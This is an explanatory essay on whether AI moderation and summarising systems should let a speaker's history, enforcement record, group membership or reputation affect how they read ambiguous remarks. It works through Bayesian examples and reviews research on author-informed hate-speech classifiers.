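# Should an AI's reading of an ambiguous remark depend on who said it?

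## Ambiguous remarks and what an AI may know about the speaker

An ambiguous remark is one that a reasonable reader could take in more than one way, where the difference matters. AI systems now interpret many such remarks as they moderate posts on social platforms, scan school accounts for signs of violence, and summarize long discussions for people who will never read the originals. Some of these systems receive only the words and the surrounding text. Others also have information about the author, such as old posts, past bans, political party, or nationality. Whether that information should affect how a system interprets the words is an open dispute in content moderation, and courts faced versions of the question long before AI systems did.

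Suppose a resident of a small town posts this about a local official: "Someone should deal with him on Friday." The post could be a threat, or an invitation for somebody else to hurt him. If the town votes on Friday, it could be a call to vote him out. If the planning committee meets that day, it could mean that somebody needs to go and talk to a difficult official. The post doesn't specify who should act or how, and "deal with" can mean anything from a patient conversation to a killing.

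Each of these is a reading, which is the meaning a person or an AI assigns to the remark. Removing the post, adding a strike to the account, banning the author and telling the police are sanctions, and the same reading can lead to any of them or to none.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". Asked in a school chat about her plans, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle, the software that monitored the school's accounts, flagged the message, and she was arrested that morning. Her mother said she was interrogated, strip-searched and kept overnight in a cell. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Her mother objected to how the software read the message, saying it picked up words and ignored their context. Gaggle's chief executive objected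 to the punishment, and said he wished the school had made it "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Under such a law, a school has very little discretion once it reads a message as a threat.

### A label or a sentence

A moderating model has to output a label. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, give the example of Meta's Llama Guard, which takes a list of harm categories and marks each post "safe" or "unsafe". The models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) reason from a policy the developer writes and return a label with their reasoning.

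An AI's label for a remark can trigger a sanction. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) describes Reddit's Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rule. The community's moderators choose in advance whether a suspected violation is queued for human review, filtered, or removed automatically, with no one checking the model's judgment first.

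AI already did half of Meta's content review in June 2026, according to a company figure reported by Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta also says that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more real violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays complaints from employees that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that break no rule. Both accounts can be true, because the 13% is an average, and a system can make fewer errors than people overall while making more on the small, difficult share of posts whose meaning is in doubt.

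A summarising model has to tell other people what someone said. Suppose a town hall clerk asks an assistant to condense four hundred comments about the official. The model can write that a resident threatened him, write that a resident urged people to vote him out, or omit the remark. Although the model attaches no label and imposes no sanction, its summary looks like a report of fact, and the reader probably won't check the thread.

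The same misreading does different damage in moderation and in summarising. If a moderating model wrongly sees a threat, the resident loses a post and perhaps an account, but usually finds out. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) promises users of Meta's platforms a right of appeal, with people making the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. If a summarising model makes the same mistake, the resident keeps the account but may never hear about the error. The clerk, and soon the official, believe that the resident made a threat, and the resident has no office to complain to.

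Missing a threat also has different consequences in moderation and in summarising. If a moderating model wrongly leaves a threat up, the official or a friend can still see it and report it. A summary that turns the threat into talk of a meeting hides the warning from the person who asked what people were saying. However, a summariser can quote the words and admit that their meaning is unclear, while a moderating model must either keep or remove the post unless it passes the decision to a person.

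### The setting of the remark

Information about the speaker is easy to confuse with information about the setting, such as the thread, the event people are discussing and the audience. We can separate them by imagining that a stranger posted the same words in the same place at the same moment. Anything that would stay the same is part of the setting. For example, the town would still vote on Friday, and the comment just above would still be a question about who was going to the planning committee.

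Hardly anyone disputes that the setting should count. Meta's *Community Standards* provide for the removal of "ambiguous or implicit language" when additional context makes the violation reasonably clear. Twitch, the live-streaming platform, allows some otherwise forbidden words "as terms of endearment when such intent is clear". Such rules are harder to apply by machine. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of Twitch's automatic filter, found that the filter relied on slurs as a sign of hate and handled context poorly. The Tennessee girl's defence also rested on setting alone, since her friends' teasing earlier the same day explained the joke without any need to know what she had written the year before.

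Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy allows the company to remove a veiled threat without considering the author's past. When a coded statement does not spell out a method of violence, the policy requires two signals before removal. One concerns the threat itself: a retaliatory context, an allusion to past or fictional violence, a threatening call to action, or a hint that the author knows something sensitive, such as where the target lives. The other concerns the circumstances: local expertise confirms that the words could lead to imminent violence, the target or a representative reports the post, or the target is a child. "Someone should deal with him on Friday" might count as a threatening call to action, but Meta would also need a signal from the second list, such as a report from the target. One of the author's old posts could still matter if it reveals the grievance that makes the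 context retaliatory.

In experiments, the setting has changed people's judgement only modestly. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that showing annotators the previous comment and the discussion's title had a statistically significant effect, but only in 5.2% of one dataset, and the classifiers of the time did not improve with the extra text. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, found that the surrounding conversation mostly moved labels from toxic to harmless, because the conversations were mostly friendly or neutral. In an earlier experiment that they discuss, most of the changes went the other way. A figure near 5% is weaker evidence against the importance of context than it looks, because most comments are plainly rude or plainly not, and one would expect the setting to matter only for the few whose meaning depends on it.

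In those few cases, moderators often lack the information they need. One practitioner in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) said that so much happens within friendships that it is sometimes hard to tell "friendly banter" from "true harm". Friendship fails the stranger test because it would be absent if someone else had written the same words. It is information about the speaker, and a platform mostly learns of it from the two people's earlier exchanges.

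### Four kinds of information about a speaker

Anything an AI might know about the resident comes from the resident, the platform, other people who resemble the resident, or what the public says.

Speaker history is what the same person has said before, and earlier statements on the same matter bear most directly on the remark. If the resident wrote on Tuesday, "Bring a neighbour on Friday, turnout decides this," the remark is very probably about the vote. If the resident instead posted a photograph of the official's front door on Tuesday, the remark looks quite different. This evidence concerns the same target and the same day, and is in the speaker's own words. It can still mislead, because people calm down or lose their temper between posts, and whoever picks out the old posts can choose selectively.

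The enforcement record is the list of strikes, removals and bans that a platform has logged against an account, right or wrong. It is easy to consult, but it contains the platform's earlier readings of what the person said, some of them mistaken, rather than the person's words. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that a fault at the chat platform may have caused around 8,200 erroneous bans. In comments to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, users complained that strangers had broken into their accounts and that Meta then disabled the accounts for what the intruders did (*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). If these users' versions of events are right, a record may describe someone else's conduct.

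An accurate record can also be irrelevant. In the case before the Board, the account's violations over one year included nudity and sexual solicitation as well as threats and hateful conduct. A strike for nudity is very weak evidence of what someone means by "deal with him".

Group membership is the community, party, nationality or other category to which a speaker belongs or is thought to belong. The resident may be a member of the party that opposes the official, or come from a country whose politics the model associates with violence. Membership matters most for slurs that a targeted community has taken up for its own use, because a word that is an insult from an outsider may be a greeting between members. The AI often has to guess the speaker's group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate such words, used a prompt that tells the model to consider "who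 the assumed speaker is". A wrong guess can lead the AI to misread the word. Even when the guess is correct, the AI learns only how other members of the group tend to talk.

Public reputation is what other people say or believe about the speaker. The town may know the resident as a comedian, or as a man who once hit a referee. In the Instagram case, the threatened journalist told the Board that the account holder had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. If true, this is highly relevant, but it came from the other party to the dispute, and a platform has few ways to check it. If the speaker is famous, a language model may have learned their reputation in training, without being told it by anyone in the conversation.

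### Blind and informed readings

A blind reading uses only the words and their immediate setting. An informed reading also uses one or more of the four kinds of information about the speaker. A blind reader of the resident's post still knows that there is an election on Friday, but doesn't know about Tuesday's post, the three old strikes, the party card or the gossip.

Either method can produce false positives, where the reader treats a harmless remark as harmful, and false negatives, where the reader treats a harmful remark as harmless. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless remarks wrongly treated as harmful. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, Lurye reported; over 200 came from homework. Two-thirds is the share of alerts that were wrong, and calculating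 the false positive rate would also require a count of every harmless thing the students wrote. If that came to a million items, an invented figure, roughly 800 false alarms would make a rate of 0.08%. The share of wrong alerts would help a principal decide how seriously to take the next alert, but a student wondering about the chance of a summons needs the false positive rate. Neither figure measures how many real threats the software missed, though officials in Lawrence credit it with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

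The Instagram case shows the harm a false negative can do. Two posts put a bullseye over the journalist's face, and Meta reviewed neither promptly. She complained through employees she knew. After her first complaint, staff removed a post that called her a "whore" but left the bullseyes up. They identified the threats and disabled the account only after her second complaint. She told the Oversight Board that by then the abuse had forced her into security measures that restricted her work and private life. The Board considered both threats clear, so ambiguity does not explain why Meta missed them. But Meta's staff read the posts about her together only after she had used her contacts, and a reader who starts from one post in isolation has no reason to look for the others.

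Supporters of informed reading start from how people understand each other. A remark means what its author meant by it, and people work that out partly from who the author is. Neumann and colleagues quote the writer Maggie Nelson: "Words change depending on who speaks them; there is no cure." On this view, a blind reading isn't neutral either, because a reader who knows nothing about the resident still has to assume, in effect, that the resident is typical of people who write such sentences. Knowing the resident's past replaces that guess with a better one. An official with a stalker gets protection sooner, and a resident who has spent a month urging people to vote doesn't lose an account over one loose sentence. If strikes are unreliable and group membership is unfair, supporters think an AI should leave those out but still consider what the resident wrote about the same official on Tuesday.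 They argue that an AI that ignores good evidence will make more mistakes that harm people.

Supporters of blind reading would have the AI consider only the words and their setting. They argue that a rule about speech should treat two people alike if they post the same sentence in the same thread. Once the past affects the reading, one error can also lead to another. A mistaken strike makes the next ambiguous remark look hostile, which leads to another strike that seems to confirm the first. Speakers can argue about what a sentence means, but few can contest a file they have never seen. A person who once said something vicious could never again speak loosely, while someone with a clean record could use it to hide a real threat. Criminal courts limit what a jury may hear about a defendant's past out of a similar worry. Under blind reading, a platform can still consider the past after it has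 found a violation and must choose between a warning and a ban. But if the post was a call to vote, there is no violation to punish, however many old strikes the resident has.

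## How a speaker's past changes the probability of a meaning

Supporters of informed reading can put their case as a calculation. Before looking at the words, a reader already has some idea of how often remarks about the official are threats. The words then push that estimate up or down. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, combines the two:

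> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability the reader gives a meaning before taking the words into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the words are if the speaker means one thing than if the speaker means the other. The posterior is the probability of the meaning after the reader combines the prior with the likelihood ratio. Odds are another way of writing a probability. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or one chance in favour for every four against.

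Suppose a person who means a threat is four times as likely to write "Someone should deal with him on Friday" as a person who means something harmless, such as a vote or a meeting. (This figure and the priors below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) If one in a hundred remarks about the official is a threat, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by four gives odds of 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Now suppose the resident has threatened the official before, so the reader starts at 20%. The odds go from 1 to 4 to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%.

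"Four times as likely" means an 80% chance that the remark is a threat only if threats and harmless remarks were equally common to begin with. Lawyers call a closely related mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a survey of how scholars apply probability to trials, illustrates it with blood evidence. If 5% of unconnected people would match the blood at a crime scene by chance, a juror may think that a matching defendant is 95% likely to be its source. But if the defendant had only a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises it to about 17%.

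The prior matters much less when the words are nearly explicit. Suppose the resident had written something a thousand times as likely from a person who means a threat:

| Prior | After ambiguous words (likelihood ratio 4) | After nearly explicit words (likelihood ratio 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4% | about 91% |
| 20% | 50% | about 99.6% |

The earlier threat changes the probability by 46 percentage points when the words are ambiguous, and by fewer than 9 when they are nearly explicit. A Minnesota paternity case in the same survey follows the same pattern as the right-hand column. An expert put the chance that an unrelated man would match the child's genes at 1 in 1,121, so even a prior of 1% gave a 92% probability that the defendant was the father, and any prior above about 0.8% gave more than 90%. The court therefore hardly needed to argue about the prior, but a reader does need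 to when the likelihood ratio is only four.

A blind reader needs a prior too, and the choice makes a large difference. A sensible prior is something like the 1% average. A reader who instead starts at fifty-fifty, because there are two possible meanings and no information, will put the resident's post at 80% likely to be a threat. Almost nobody would defend that prior for an ordinary resident.

### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

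The calculation also fits the philosopher Paul Grice's well-known account of how people understand one another. Grice treated talking as a kind of purposeful, rational action. A listener assumes that the speaker is trying to get something across, and works backward from the words to the purpose. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, model this inference with Bayes' rule. The listener in their model estimates how likely the words are under each meaning by considering what else the speaker could have said.

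One example has three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker who can mention either a hat or glasses says, "My friend has glasses." Two faces fit that description, but a speaker whose friend had both could have said "hat", which fits only one face. In the simplest version of the model, such a speaker says "hat" two times in three and "glasses" one time in three, while a speaker whose friend has only glasses always says "glasses". The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, and if both faces were equally probable at the start, the listener should be 75% sure that the friend has only glasses. People who play this game tend to make the same inference.

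If the resident wanted the official voted out, they could have written "vote him out", which is as short and much clearer. Choosing a vaguer phrase is evidence that they meant something they preferred not to spell out, but only slight evidence, because people write carelessly. The model also assumes a speaker who wants to be understood, whereas someone making a veiled threat wants the official to understand and the moderator not to. Goodman and Frank list the mixing of cooperative and competitive goals among their field's open questions, so a ratio of four for veiled threats is at best a considered guess.

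A listener who is unsure what sort of speaker is talking has to infer the sort of speaker and the meaning together. If a friend says that her kettle cost a thousand dollars, she may be reporting the price or complaining about it. Kettles almost never cost that much, so the complaint is the better guess, and it is better still if the listener knows that she exaggerates about everything. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a paper on how people understand AI alerts under time pressure, explains that a listener whose prior strongly favours one meaning can be confident about a message that leaves another listener uncertain.

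A speaker's past can change the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. The review *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (Wu and Cai, 2024) gives the example of "bonnet", which is part of a car to British speakers and a hat to Americans. Listeners were more likely to think of a car when the speaker was British. British and American speakers may talk about cars and hats equally often, which would make the prior the same for both, but they differ in how likely they are to use "bonnet" for each thing.

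"Deal with" could work in the same way. If the resident writes that someone should deal with the bins, the plumber and the school's car park, they are much more likely than most people to use the phrase when they mean no harm. Suppose they are just as likely to use it then as when they are making a threat. The likelihood ratio is then 1 instead of 4, so the phrase is no evidence either way, and a 20% prior probability of a threat stays at 20% instead of rising to 50%.

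People quickly learn how a particular speaker uses words. In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen showed participants scenes in which a man tells a girl how likely she is to get a gumball of the colour she wants from a machine. Some participants first met a cautious speaker and others a confident one. After brief exposure, they changed both what they expected that speaker to say and what they took words such as "might" and "probably" to mean. In the model that best fitted their answers, listeners learned both what the speaker's words cover and which words the speaker prefers. The experiment did not test threats, and nobody in it had a motive to mislead. It shows that people use a speaker's past phrasing, but researchers have to measure on real posts whether doing so makes a classifier more accurate.

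### When the past clears a speaker

A speaker's past can lower the likelihood ratio, so even a remark that looks explicit may probably be harmless. Suppose the resident writes a weekly satirical column about the council, and this week's column includes the line, "Somebody should poison the tea urn on Friday." From an ordinary resident, those words might have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which would make the probability of a threat about 91% even with a 1% prior. But the columnist has previously proposed flooding the chamber and selling the mayor. Because this author often writes such sentences harmlessly, the ratio might be only 5, and the same prior would give a probability of about 5%. In the table above, the past had little effect on nearly explicit words because it changed only the prior.

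Katz, Blasko and Kazmerski (2004), in *Saying What You Don't Mean*, quote the Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian, who listed the speaker's character, along with the delivery and the nature of the subject, as a sign that words are ironic. They also review experiments in which people read short stories containing a remark such as "that child is a precious gem". Readers found the remark more sarcastic when the speaker was a comedian or a factory worker than when the speaker was a priest or a teacher, and more sarcastic from a man than from a woman.

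These readers went by the speaker's occupation and sex, without knowing what the speaker had said before. That method helps only some speakers. A dark joke gets the benefit of the doubt from a factory worker but not from a teacher, because people expect factory workers to joke. The columnist's defence is better evidence because it consists of the columnist's own sentences.

### From a probability to a sanction

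Whether a platform should ban a speaker depends on the harm of each possible mistake as well as the posterior probability p that the remark is a threat. A ban is worth imposing when its expected harm, (1 − p) times the harm of banning a harmless speaker, is smaller than the expected harm of doing nothing, p times the harm of a missed threat. Equivalently, the posterior odds, p/(1 − p), must exceed the harm of a wrongful ban divided by the harm of a missed threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same formula for criminal verdicts. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the court needs a 90% probability of guilt, and if the two are equally bad it needs 50%.

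The same probability that a post is a threat can justify one response and not another, because some mistakes are worse than others. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as leaving a threatening account in place, the platform should be 90% sure before it bans anyone. Sending a harmless post to a human moderator wastes a few minutes. If missing a real threat is nineteen times as bad as that, review makes sense when the probability of a threat is above 5%. The post by the resident with the earlier threat, at 50%, goes to a moderator, and the resident keeps the account. The resident about whom nothing is known, at 4%, is neither reviewed nor banned. The past can matter even when the words are explicit. A platform that wanted to be 95% sure before telling the police would report the speaker at 99.6% in the table but not the one at 91%.

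The threshold for acting on a suspicion depends on how harmful it is to miss a harmful remark relative to punishing a harmless one, a ratio platforms seldom publish. A more serious suspicion doesn't automatically lower the threshold, because both errors can become more harmful. Missing a death threat is worse than missing an insult, but telling the police that an innocent person made a death threat is also worse than deleting a harmless joke.

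The formula also creates a problem for supporters of informed reading. With a likelihood ratio of four, the posterior reaches 90% only if the prior was already about 69%. A platform that required 90% confidence to ban the resident for this post would therefore have to believe, before reading the post, that it was probably a threat. The platform would then be banning the resident mainly for earlier conduct.

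A philosophical case makes people uneasy for a similar reason. Ninety-nine of a hundred prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and one takes no part. Any given prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would refuse to convict on that alone. Supporters of informed reading can answer that the resident made Tuesday's threat, whereas the prisoner merely stood in the same yard as the guilty. That difference is real, but the threat is still not the act for which the platform would impose the ban. It seems fairer to sanction the threat itself and let it justify nothing more than a moderator's review of Friday's ambiguous post.

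### Which parts of the past are relevant

US federal courts treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Many scholars express this as a likelihood ratio and count evidence as relevant when the ratio is anything other than one. A reader can apply the same test to an item in a speaker's past by comparing how often it appears in the pasts of people who mean a threat and of people who mean something harmless.

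The rarity of a fact about a speaker is a poor guide to what the speaker means. The encyclopedia gives the example of a child who rocks back and forth in a case of suspected abuse. Only 3% of children who have not been abused do this, but perhaps only 3% of abused children do too, in which case the rocking is not evidence of abuse. Likewise, an old strike for nudity is evidence of a threat only if such strikes are more common among residents who make threats than among harmless ones.

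In the worked example, an earlier threat against the same official raises the prior from 1% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by almost 25. This assumes that such a threat is about 25 times as common in the past of people who are now making another one as in the past of people who are not. The post itself multiplies the odds by only four, so the past changes them by a factor about six times as large. This may be right, but anyone who relies on it should know that the result depends mostly on the past and should have some evidence for the 25.

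General bad character lies somewhere between these, and its effects can cancel out. A resident who swears at everyone may be somewhat more likely than average to make a threat, say twice as likely, but probably also uses violent language about traffic, football and the weather. If that habit halves the likelihood ratio of the words, the probability that a remark is a threat is about the same as for an average resident. A moderator who raises the prior because of the swearing but forgets to lower the ratio will repeatedly misread people who talk this way.

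Some evidence matters even though it doesn't directly favour a threat over a harmless meaning. Suppose the resident posted on Wednesday, "I'll be at the town hall on Friday." Someone planning to confront the official with a question is as likely to write that as someone planning to hit him. Legal scholars argue about a similar puzzle, in which a murder suspect drove to the victim's town before the killing and the defence says he was visiting his mother. One answer is that the drive makes it more likely that he was there, as he had to be to commit the murder. The Wednesday post likewise makes it more likely that the resident will be at the town hall, which a moderator would want to know when deciding how urgently to act.

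### How old the past may be

Bayes' rule doesn't specify when an old remark should stop counting. But the prior is the probability that this particular remark is a threat, and a person who once made a threat also makes many other remarks. If the resident threatened the official three years ago and has since posted fifty ordinary complaints about him, the prior is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The ambiguous words raise the probability to about 7%, well below 50%. If the resident has posted nothing about the official since the threat, there are no ordinary complaints to lower the prior, and the threat may deserve more weight despite its age.

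The age of a past threat therefore matters partly because of what the speaker has done since. An enforcement record is a poor guide to this because it lists violations and omits the fifty complaints that broke no rule. A platform that looks only at strikes can count the threats it has recorded, but it can't tell what share of the resident's remarks were threats.

Recent behaviour can quickly change how people respond to a speaker. In *The communicative style of a speaker can affect language comprehension?* (2010), participants read short passages ending in remarks by one of two speakers while researchers recorded their brain activity. In the first session, one speaker made 70% of the ironic remarks and the other made 30%. Irony from the less ironic speaker produced a stronger late response than that speaker's literal remarks did, while the more ironic speaker's two kinds of remark produced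 similar responses. A day later, both speakers were ironic half the time, and the irony of the previously more ironic speaker stood out instead. Brain responses don't show whether the readers understood correctly, and results about irony in a laboratory may not apply to a grudge.

A platform that wants a simple rule could give old evidence less weight. If an earlier threat multiplies the odds by 25 when it is fresh, the platform could multiply them by only 5 after a year, which halves the threat's weight on a log scale. Starting from 1%, the probability that the ambiguous post is a threat would then rise to about 17%. The one-year period is arbitrary, and a sensible period would be longer for a stalker than for someone who lost their temper over a parking fine.

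### Counting the same evidence twice

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent once the meaning is fixed. The British case of Sally Clark shows the danger of wrongly assuming independence. Two of her baby sons died suddenly, and a paediatrician testified that the chance of one such natural death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He multiplied this figure by itself to get 1 in 73 million for both. But a family's genes or home may put both children at risk, so the second death was more likely after the first than his calculation implied. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction.

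A platform can make the same mistake with a single post. Suppose the resident wrote something hostile on Tuesday. A user reported it, a moderator added a strike, and an automatic system lowered the account's trust score because of the strike. The file now contains three bad signs from one post. If the post has a likelihood ratio of 5, it raises a 1% prior to about 5%, and Friday's ambiguous remark raises that to about 17%. If a system treats the three signs as independent, it uses a ratio of 125 (5 × 5 × 5) instead of 5, and Friday's remark raises the probability to about 83%. The Stanford entry has a similar example with two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If the first films somebody who looks like the defendant, the second will too, so its footage adds little evidence.

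Repeated ambiguous remarks are a harder case. Five remarks with a likelihood ratio of four each would multiply to 1,024, which is as strong as the evidence from one nearly explicit threat. Multiplying might be right if the resident has used five different veiled phrases about the same man. If the resident has written "deal with him" five times, the most likely explanation may be that the resident talks this way, in which case the fifth use adds almost no evidence to the first.

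Another error occurs when the system stores a guess as a fact. Wu and Cai describe how listeners update their picture of a speaker with each new message, so that a child who keeps mentioning a nightly whisky gradually stops being surprising. An AI that does this needs to keep track of how sure it was of each reading. Suppose it read an earlier post as a threat with 50% confidence. If a past threat means a 20% prior and no past threat means 1%, the right prior is 10.5%, halfway between them, and Friday's remark raises it to about 32%. If the system has logged the earlier post simply as "threat", it will arrive at 50%. The extra 18 points come from treating a 50% guess as certain. The record may also contain outright errors, which this calculation leaves out.

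### Which comparison class supplies the prior

We chose to start from the share of threats among remarks about the official, which was 1%. We could have started from other groups the resident also belongs to. Perhaps 0.1% of remarks by everybody who posts on the town's page are threats, compared with perhaps 5% for people with any strike for violence and 20% for people who have threatened this official. With these starting points, the ambiguous words would give posterior probabilities of about 0.4%, 17% and 50%, instead of 4%.

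The difficulty of choosing which group's data to use when estimating a probability for one person is called the reference class problem. It came up in the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in his body. Prosecutors wanted the judge to consider the drugs he had presumably carried on earlier trips. Their expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport and calculated that he had almost certainly carried more than two kilograms in total. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge. Nobody proposed using data on toll collectors to estimate how much he had smuggled, but it is surprisingly hard to state a general rule for choosing the right group.

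A common rule is to choose the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For meaning, the narrowest class is the speaker's own earlier remarks, but there may be only a handful. Wu and Cai suggest a way to combine those remarks with group statistics. Listeners begin with what they expect from people of a certain kind, and the individual's habits gradually replace the group's as they hear more from that person. We can do the same in numbers by counting the 1% average as ten extra remarks by the resident, containing a tenth of a threat. If the resident has made five real remarks about the official and one was a threat, the prior is 1.1 out of 15, or about 7%, compared with 20% from the resident's record alone. After a hundred real remarks with one threat, it is 1%. The number of remarks the average should count as is also a judgement, and it should be lower if threats come mostly from a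 small number of people who repeat them.

Some classes predict well and still seem wrong to use. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman proposes asking whether a class is uniform, whether its statistics are robust, and whether it puts its members at an unfair disadvantage. Nationality or political party might pass the first two tests and fail the third. Harmless speakers in a class with a high prior for harmful meanings are more likely to be falsely accused over the same words, and they have done nothing to deserve it. But if membership does carry information, leaving such classes out of the prior will make some readings less accurate.

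## What classifiers gain from an author's earlier posts

The worked example used invented numbers, but researchers have measured how much an author's past helps a classifier on real posts, mostly with hate speech and sarcasm. They usually compare a classifier that gets only the text of each post with one that also gets information about the author, such as old posts or a list of followers. They train both on posts that people have labelled, then test them on labelled posts held back from training.

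Most studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100, and low precision or low recall pulls the score down.

These studies date from 2015 to 2024 and used small classifiers trained for one task, far weaker than the language models platforms use now. Many of them also used the same data, a set of about 16,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, each labelled racist, sexist or neither.

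### Early gains

Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, worked out which authors in the Waseem and Hovy data followed one another, and gave a classifier each author's position in that network. Its F1 score rose from 83.8 to 87.6. A classifier given the network position alone scored 71.3, while calling every tweet harmless would have scored about 56. The largest gain was on sexist tweets, because many of their authors followed one another.

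Some of the tweets that were classified correctly only with network information are ambiguous. One calls a woman's response "pretty terrifying", and another reads, 'Just "her body" right?' The text-only classifier marked both as harmless, while the classifier with network information marked both as sexist, as the annotators had. But the annotators had considered the surrounding discussion, which neither classifier had. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the author's network may have substituted for the missing conversation. If so, a reader who had the whole thread but didn't know the author might have done just as well.

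Simpler facts about an account helped less. Unsvåg and Gambäck (2018), in *The Effects of User Features on Twitter Hate Speech Detection*, looked at gender, follower counts, activity and profile settings in English, Portuguese and German data. No trait clearly separated people who had posted hateful tweets from those who had not, but adding these facts to a text classifier raised its F1 score a little. In English, all of them together raised it from 83 to 86. In Portuguese, follower and friend counts alone raised it from 79 to 81 and profile settings alone to 80, but adding everything at once brought no gain. Profile settings raised the German score from 65 to 71, but the German test had only 103 tweets.

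With the account information, the English classifier caught more hate but also wrongly flagged 275 of the 3,275 harmless tweets (8.4%), up from 164 (5.0%). Its overall F1 score improved, but F1 doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a platform can't use it to judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

### Learning the author instead of the language

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found a serious flaw in the Waseem and Hovy data, which is that two people had written 65% of the hateful tweets. One had written 44% of the sexist tweets and the other 96% of the racist ones. A program that labeled everything from the first person sexist, everything from the second racist, and everything else harmless would have an F1 score of 87 without using the text of any tweet. That is roughly the best score that Mishra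 and colleagues reported.

Researchers usually shuffle the tweets and hold some back for testing, so a prolific author's tweets end up in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then learn the author's favourite hashtags and turns of phrase, and label the test tweets correctly because it recognises the writer. This can happen even when the classifier receives only the text of each tweet.

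Arango and colleagues tested two leading text classifiers that had scored 93 and 94 on this data. They first corrected unrelated errors in how the original studies had handled the test tweets, which reduced the scores to 73 and 80. They then made sure that no author appeared in both training and testing, and the scores fell to 44 and 35. The second classifier caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets by unfamiliar authors.

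To fix this, they kept at most 250 tweets per author for each label and added hateful tweets from another dataset. The same two classifiers then scored 78 and 76 on unfamiliar authors. On a third dataset, the classifiers' F1 scores for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 and 62, although the new training set was half the size of the old one.

The organisers of that third dataset had declined to reveal which tweets shared an author, citing privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should focus on language rather than users. The second reason is close to the case for blind reading, but Arango and colleagues' results show that without knowing who wrote what, nobody can check whether a classifier is responding to the language or to the writer.

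In its review of earlier work, *Context Matters* (2025) describes an algorithm that detects hate speech on Twitter from patterns in tweet and account metadata instead of content. Its precision was 98% and its F1 score was 92. Before relying on this or any other very high score for new accounts, a platform would need to know whether the same accounts appeared in both training and testing.

### Past tweets, tested both ways

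Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, ran the test with and without shared authors. They collected up to 20 recent tweets from each author in three datasets: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson and colleagues', which separates hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, and Arango and colleagues' combination of the two. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the labels with equal weight.

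| Dataset | Shared authors: text only | Shared authors: with past tweets | New authors: text only | New authors: with past tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 80.3 | 87.6 | 61.1 | 63.6 |
| Davidson | 69.9 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Combined | 82.0 | 84.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |

Past tweets added more than seven points on the Waseem and Hovy data when the same authors appeared in the training and test data, but only 2.5 when the test authors were new. In the other two datasets, the gain with new authors was close to zero. Missing history may partly explain the Davidson result, since about 28% of its tweets came from people with five or fewer past tweets available. Even the small gains may be overstated, because Chaudhry and Lease collected each author's latest tweets. Some of those may have been posted after the tweet being classified, so a moderator would not have had them.

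In a best-case example, an author wrote that he confused a woman with ten others, "which is why their pay is lower btw. supply vs. demand." He had also tweeted "#FeminismIsAwful", and the classifier, given his past tweets, correctly labelled the remark as sexist. Past tweets raised its accuracy for this author from 53% to 87%, but he was one of the most prolific authors in the data, so part of that improvement may come from the classifier recognising him.

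The classifier turned each of the 20 earlier tweets into a list of numbers and averaged the lists, which keeps a rough impression of what someone tends to write about but loses what any single tweet said. An average of the resident's posts would show that they often complain about the council, but not that they asked neighbours on Tuesday to turn out for the vote. Supporters of informed reading mostly want posts like Tuesday's to count, and these experiments barely tested the effect of such posts.

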